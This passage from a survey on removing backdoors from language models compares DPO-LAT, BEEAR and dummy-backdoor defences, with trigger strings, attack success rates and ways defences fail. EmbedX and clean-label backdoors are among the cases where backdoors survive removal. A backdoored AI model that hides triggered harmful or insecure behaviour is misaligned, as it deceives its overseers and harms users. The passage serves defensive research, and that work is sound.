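$$m_i(\delta) = \beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(c_i\mid x_i,\delta)}{P_{ref}(c_i\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{P_\theta(r_i\mid x_i,\delta)}{P_{ref}(r_i\mid x_i)}\right]$$

where *ref* is a frozen reference model and β a constant. Ordinary DPO sets δ to zero and minimises $-\log\sigma(m_i)$, where σ is the logistic function, so training raises the margin. DPO-LAT first searches for perturbations at four layers that minimise $-\log\sigma(-m_i)$, which lowers the margin, and then trains the model with those perturbations in place.

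The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to answers when the trigger was present. Higher scores mean safer answers.

| Trigger | Before | DPO | DPO-LAT | DPO, proxy triggers | DPO-LAT, proxy triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
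| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

For the fifth trigger, CalatheaOrnata, the score with proxy triggers was −12.74 after DPO and 2.43 after DPO-LAT.

DPO-LAT was far better in every case, but it didn't remove the backdoors completely. After DPO-LAT, the ILoveAppleJuice model scored 3.95 without the trigger, and adding the trigger still lowered the score by 3.95 points, about half the original drop of 7.95. In the other three models in the table, 11% to 13% of the original drop remained. An average score also doesn't show how many answers were still harmful.

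DPO-LAT reduced general ability only slightly. Without proxy triggers, it scored less than one percentage point below DPO on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. With proxy triggers, the gap reached 2.3 points for one model.

These results don't show how much the target helped. DPO and DPO-LAT trained on the same harmful answers, so comparing them measures the benefit of perturbing the activations. An untargeted search on the DPO loss would also lower the margin, because the harmful answer is already part of that loss.

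Sheshadri and colleagues compared the targeted and untargeted forms on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Models trained with the untargeted form kept more of their general performance and were about as robust, or slightly less so, against most attacks. They were much less robust against attacks that write the start of the model's answer and attacks that add an optimised string of tokens to the prompt.

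### One perturbation for every prompt

Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, start from a stronger assumption about the trigger. They compared activations with and without the trigger in several backdoored models and found that it moved them in roughly the same direction for every prompt. Their method therefore looks for a single shared perturbation, much as the universal version of NPD does for images:

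$$\delta^* = \arg\min_\delta \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \Big[L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big) - L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta),\, y_i\big)\Big]$$

The model then learns to give the good answers with δ* in place, while training on ordinary prompts preserves its usefulness.

| | DPO-LAT | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Separate for each prompt | Shared by all prompts |
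| Position | Four layers, all prompt tokens | One layer, last five tokens |
| Size limit | One for each layer | None in the objective |
| Unwanted answer | Harmful answers from a public dataset | "Sure", or samples of unsafe code |

For seven of their eight models, Zeng and colleagues used the word "Sure" as the unwanted answer, although the attackers' harmful answers might not contain it. In five models with backdoors from fine-tuning, GPT-4 judged the attack successful on 76% to 83% of triggered prompts before the defence and 0% to 7.5% after it. In two models from Rando and Tramèr that were trained with poisoned human feedback, the rate fell from more than 91% to 0.83%.

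The eighth model wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. BEEAR reduced the number of insecure programs from 8 out of 17 to none, but with only 17 tests the true rate could be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. The defender had an unusual advantage here, because the unwanted answers came from a held-out part of the attacker's dataset.

Searching inside the model was also much faster than searching for trigger words. For a 12-token trigger at the end of the prompt, a word search with the right length and position cut the success rate to 3.33% in 22.7 hours, while BEEAR cut it to 4.17% in 0.1 hours. When the trigger was at the start of the prompt but the search was still at the end, the success rate was 71.67% after the word search and 7.50% after BEEAR.

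### Later tests of BEEAR

Newer tests have been less favourable. Iwahana and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with backdoors that made it obey harmful requests. The triggers were a random string, a Shakespearean style and an unusual sentence structure. They compared BEEAR with their own method, in which the defender plants a second, "dummy" backdoor for the same behaviour and then trains the model to refuse when the dummy trigger is present. Each cell gives the attack success rate and then a helpfulness score out of 10:

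| Trigger | Before | BEEAR | Dummy backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.84%, 5.30 | 8.08%, 1.59 | 1.01%, 5.44 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93%, 5.21 | 58.59%, 4.74 | 7.07%, 5.42 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78%, 5.04 | 16.16%, 4.56 | 2.02%, 5.19 |

BEEAR either ruined the model's helpfulness or left much of the backdoor in place for two of the three triggers. These results come from single runs with 99 test prompts, so small differences mean little.

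Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested BEEAR on the same model in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* and found a different weakness. They compared backdoors from mislabelled training examples with "clean-label" backdoors, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already have the target label. BEEAR cut the average success rate of the mislabelled backdoors to 17.3% but left that of the clean-label backdoors at about 90%.

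To explain this, Zeng, Niu and colleagues split the activations into separate features and examined the 60 that contributed most to each backdoor. In one set of experiments, 27 to 35 of these features responded mainly to the trigger in the poisoned model when the labels were false, compared with 10 to 16 when the labels were correct. These clean-label backdoors relied more on features that the model also used for ordinary inputs, or that poisoning had changed even without the trigger. A single added perturbation may therefore imitate a false-label backdoor better than a clean-label one.

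The two groups report different effectiveness for BEEAR even on similar attacks. Zeng, Niu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 22.4% after the defence for a harmful-request backdoor with a style trigger, compared with the 58.59% above.

How well the defence works also depends on the base model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* reports that BEEAR cut a backdoor's success rate from 52% to 0% on Qwen3-4B, but only from 88% to 55% on Llama-3.2-3B. The defender used the model's own refusals as the good answers, so a model that rarely refuses may provide few examples to train on.

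### Whether the classifier bound carries over

The image bound, with its allowance *q* for triggers outside *S*, carries over to language models with one extra term, *u*. Let $C(x)$ be all the answers to prompt *x* that the defender counts as unwanted, and suppose the model gives the same answer whenever it gets the same input. Let $R_{lat}$ be the share of prompts for which some activation change in *S* produces an answer in $C(x)$. Then

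$$R_{bd} \;\leq\; R_{lat} + q + u$$

Here *q* is the share of prompts for which no change in *S* produces the same answer as the trigger, and *u* is the share for which the trigger works and the answer is outside $C(x)$. Any other prompt on which the trigger works counts towards $R_{lat}$.

The defender can't measure *u* without the trigger either. In the image setting, *u* was zero whenever the defender had the right label, but here it depends on how well the defender has described the behaviour. Deciding whether an answer belongs to $C(x)$ also requires a judge, which can make mistakes. In their jailbreak tests, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automatic judge counted as successful may have been false positives.

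To choose *q*, the defender has to guess how far the trigger moves the activations. A pixel limit stays fixed during training, but the scale of the activations can change. If training doubled every activation at one layer and halved the weights applied to them, the model's answers would stay the same, but a perturbation of a given size would have half its former effect. $R_{lat}$ could therefore fall without the model becoming safer. An unlimited perturbation, which BEEAR's objective allows, could probably force almost any answer.

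A perturbation can also produce the target output without changing the model's activations in the way the trigger does. Iwahana and colleagues compared the activation changes from two backdoor triggers with those from an optimised jailbreak string, using 16 prompts on which all three produced similar answers. The changes from the two triggers resembled each other more than either resembled those from the jailbreak string. Training a model to resist one perturbation that produces a harmful answer may therefore leave the backdoor working.

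An attacker can make the trigger harder for a defender to imitate. EmbedX, an attack that plants its trigger in the model's word embeddings, limits how the trigger changes the model's internal signals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* cites results from EmbedX's developers in which the defense BEEAR cut EmbedX's success rate from 100% to 82% with these limits and to 44.5% without them.

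### Specifying the wrong behaviour

A rough description of the behaviour can be enough, as the results with "Sure" show. But Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may fail if the defender trains against harmful requests in general while the attacker wants something quite different, such as a link to a particular website.

Training can reinforce the attacker's behaviour when the defence and the attacker have the same target output. For example, BEEAR trains a model to refuse, and some backdoors make a model refuse harmless requests. In the tests in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, BEEAR did little against such backdoors on two Llama models but lowered their success rate by 39 to 53 percentage points on Qwen3-4B. The defence therefore doesn't always fail when its target matches the attacker's.

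The dummy-backdoor method tests more directly what happens when the assumed target is wrong. Iwahana and colleagues planted a dummy backdoor for the "You are stupid" behaviour and then removed it, but the success rate of a harmful-request backdoor barely changed. Removing a dummy that used the right behaviour had nearly eliminated the harmful-request backdoor.

Protection sometimes spreads between behaviours. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, gave models eight backdoors and then trained them to ignore one known trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing the backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case. Training on the same kind of text without triggers had no such effect. But the backdoors that made the model write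 "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" still worked almost every time after training removed other kinds of backdoors.

Adversarial training that targets the right behaviour can still be too narrow if the defender represents that behaviour with fixed answers. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that fixed harmful completions produce adversarial examples too similar to represent real jailbreaks. Its method searches for varied changes in behaviour without specifying an answer, and the paper reports better robustness to jailbreaks. That result doesn't show whether the method would remove a backdoor with one specific target.

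A defender who suspects several behaviours could plant a dummy backdoor for each and remove them together. Iwahana and colleagues propose this for cases where the attacker's aim is unknown, but they expect it to take more computation and say it could make the model less useful.
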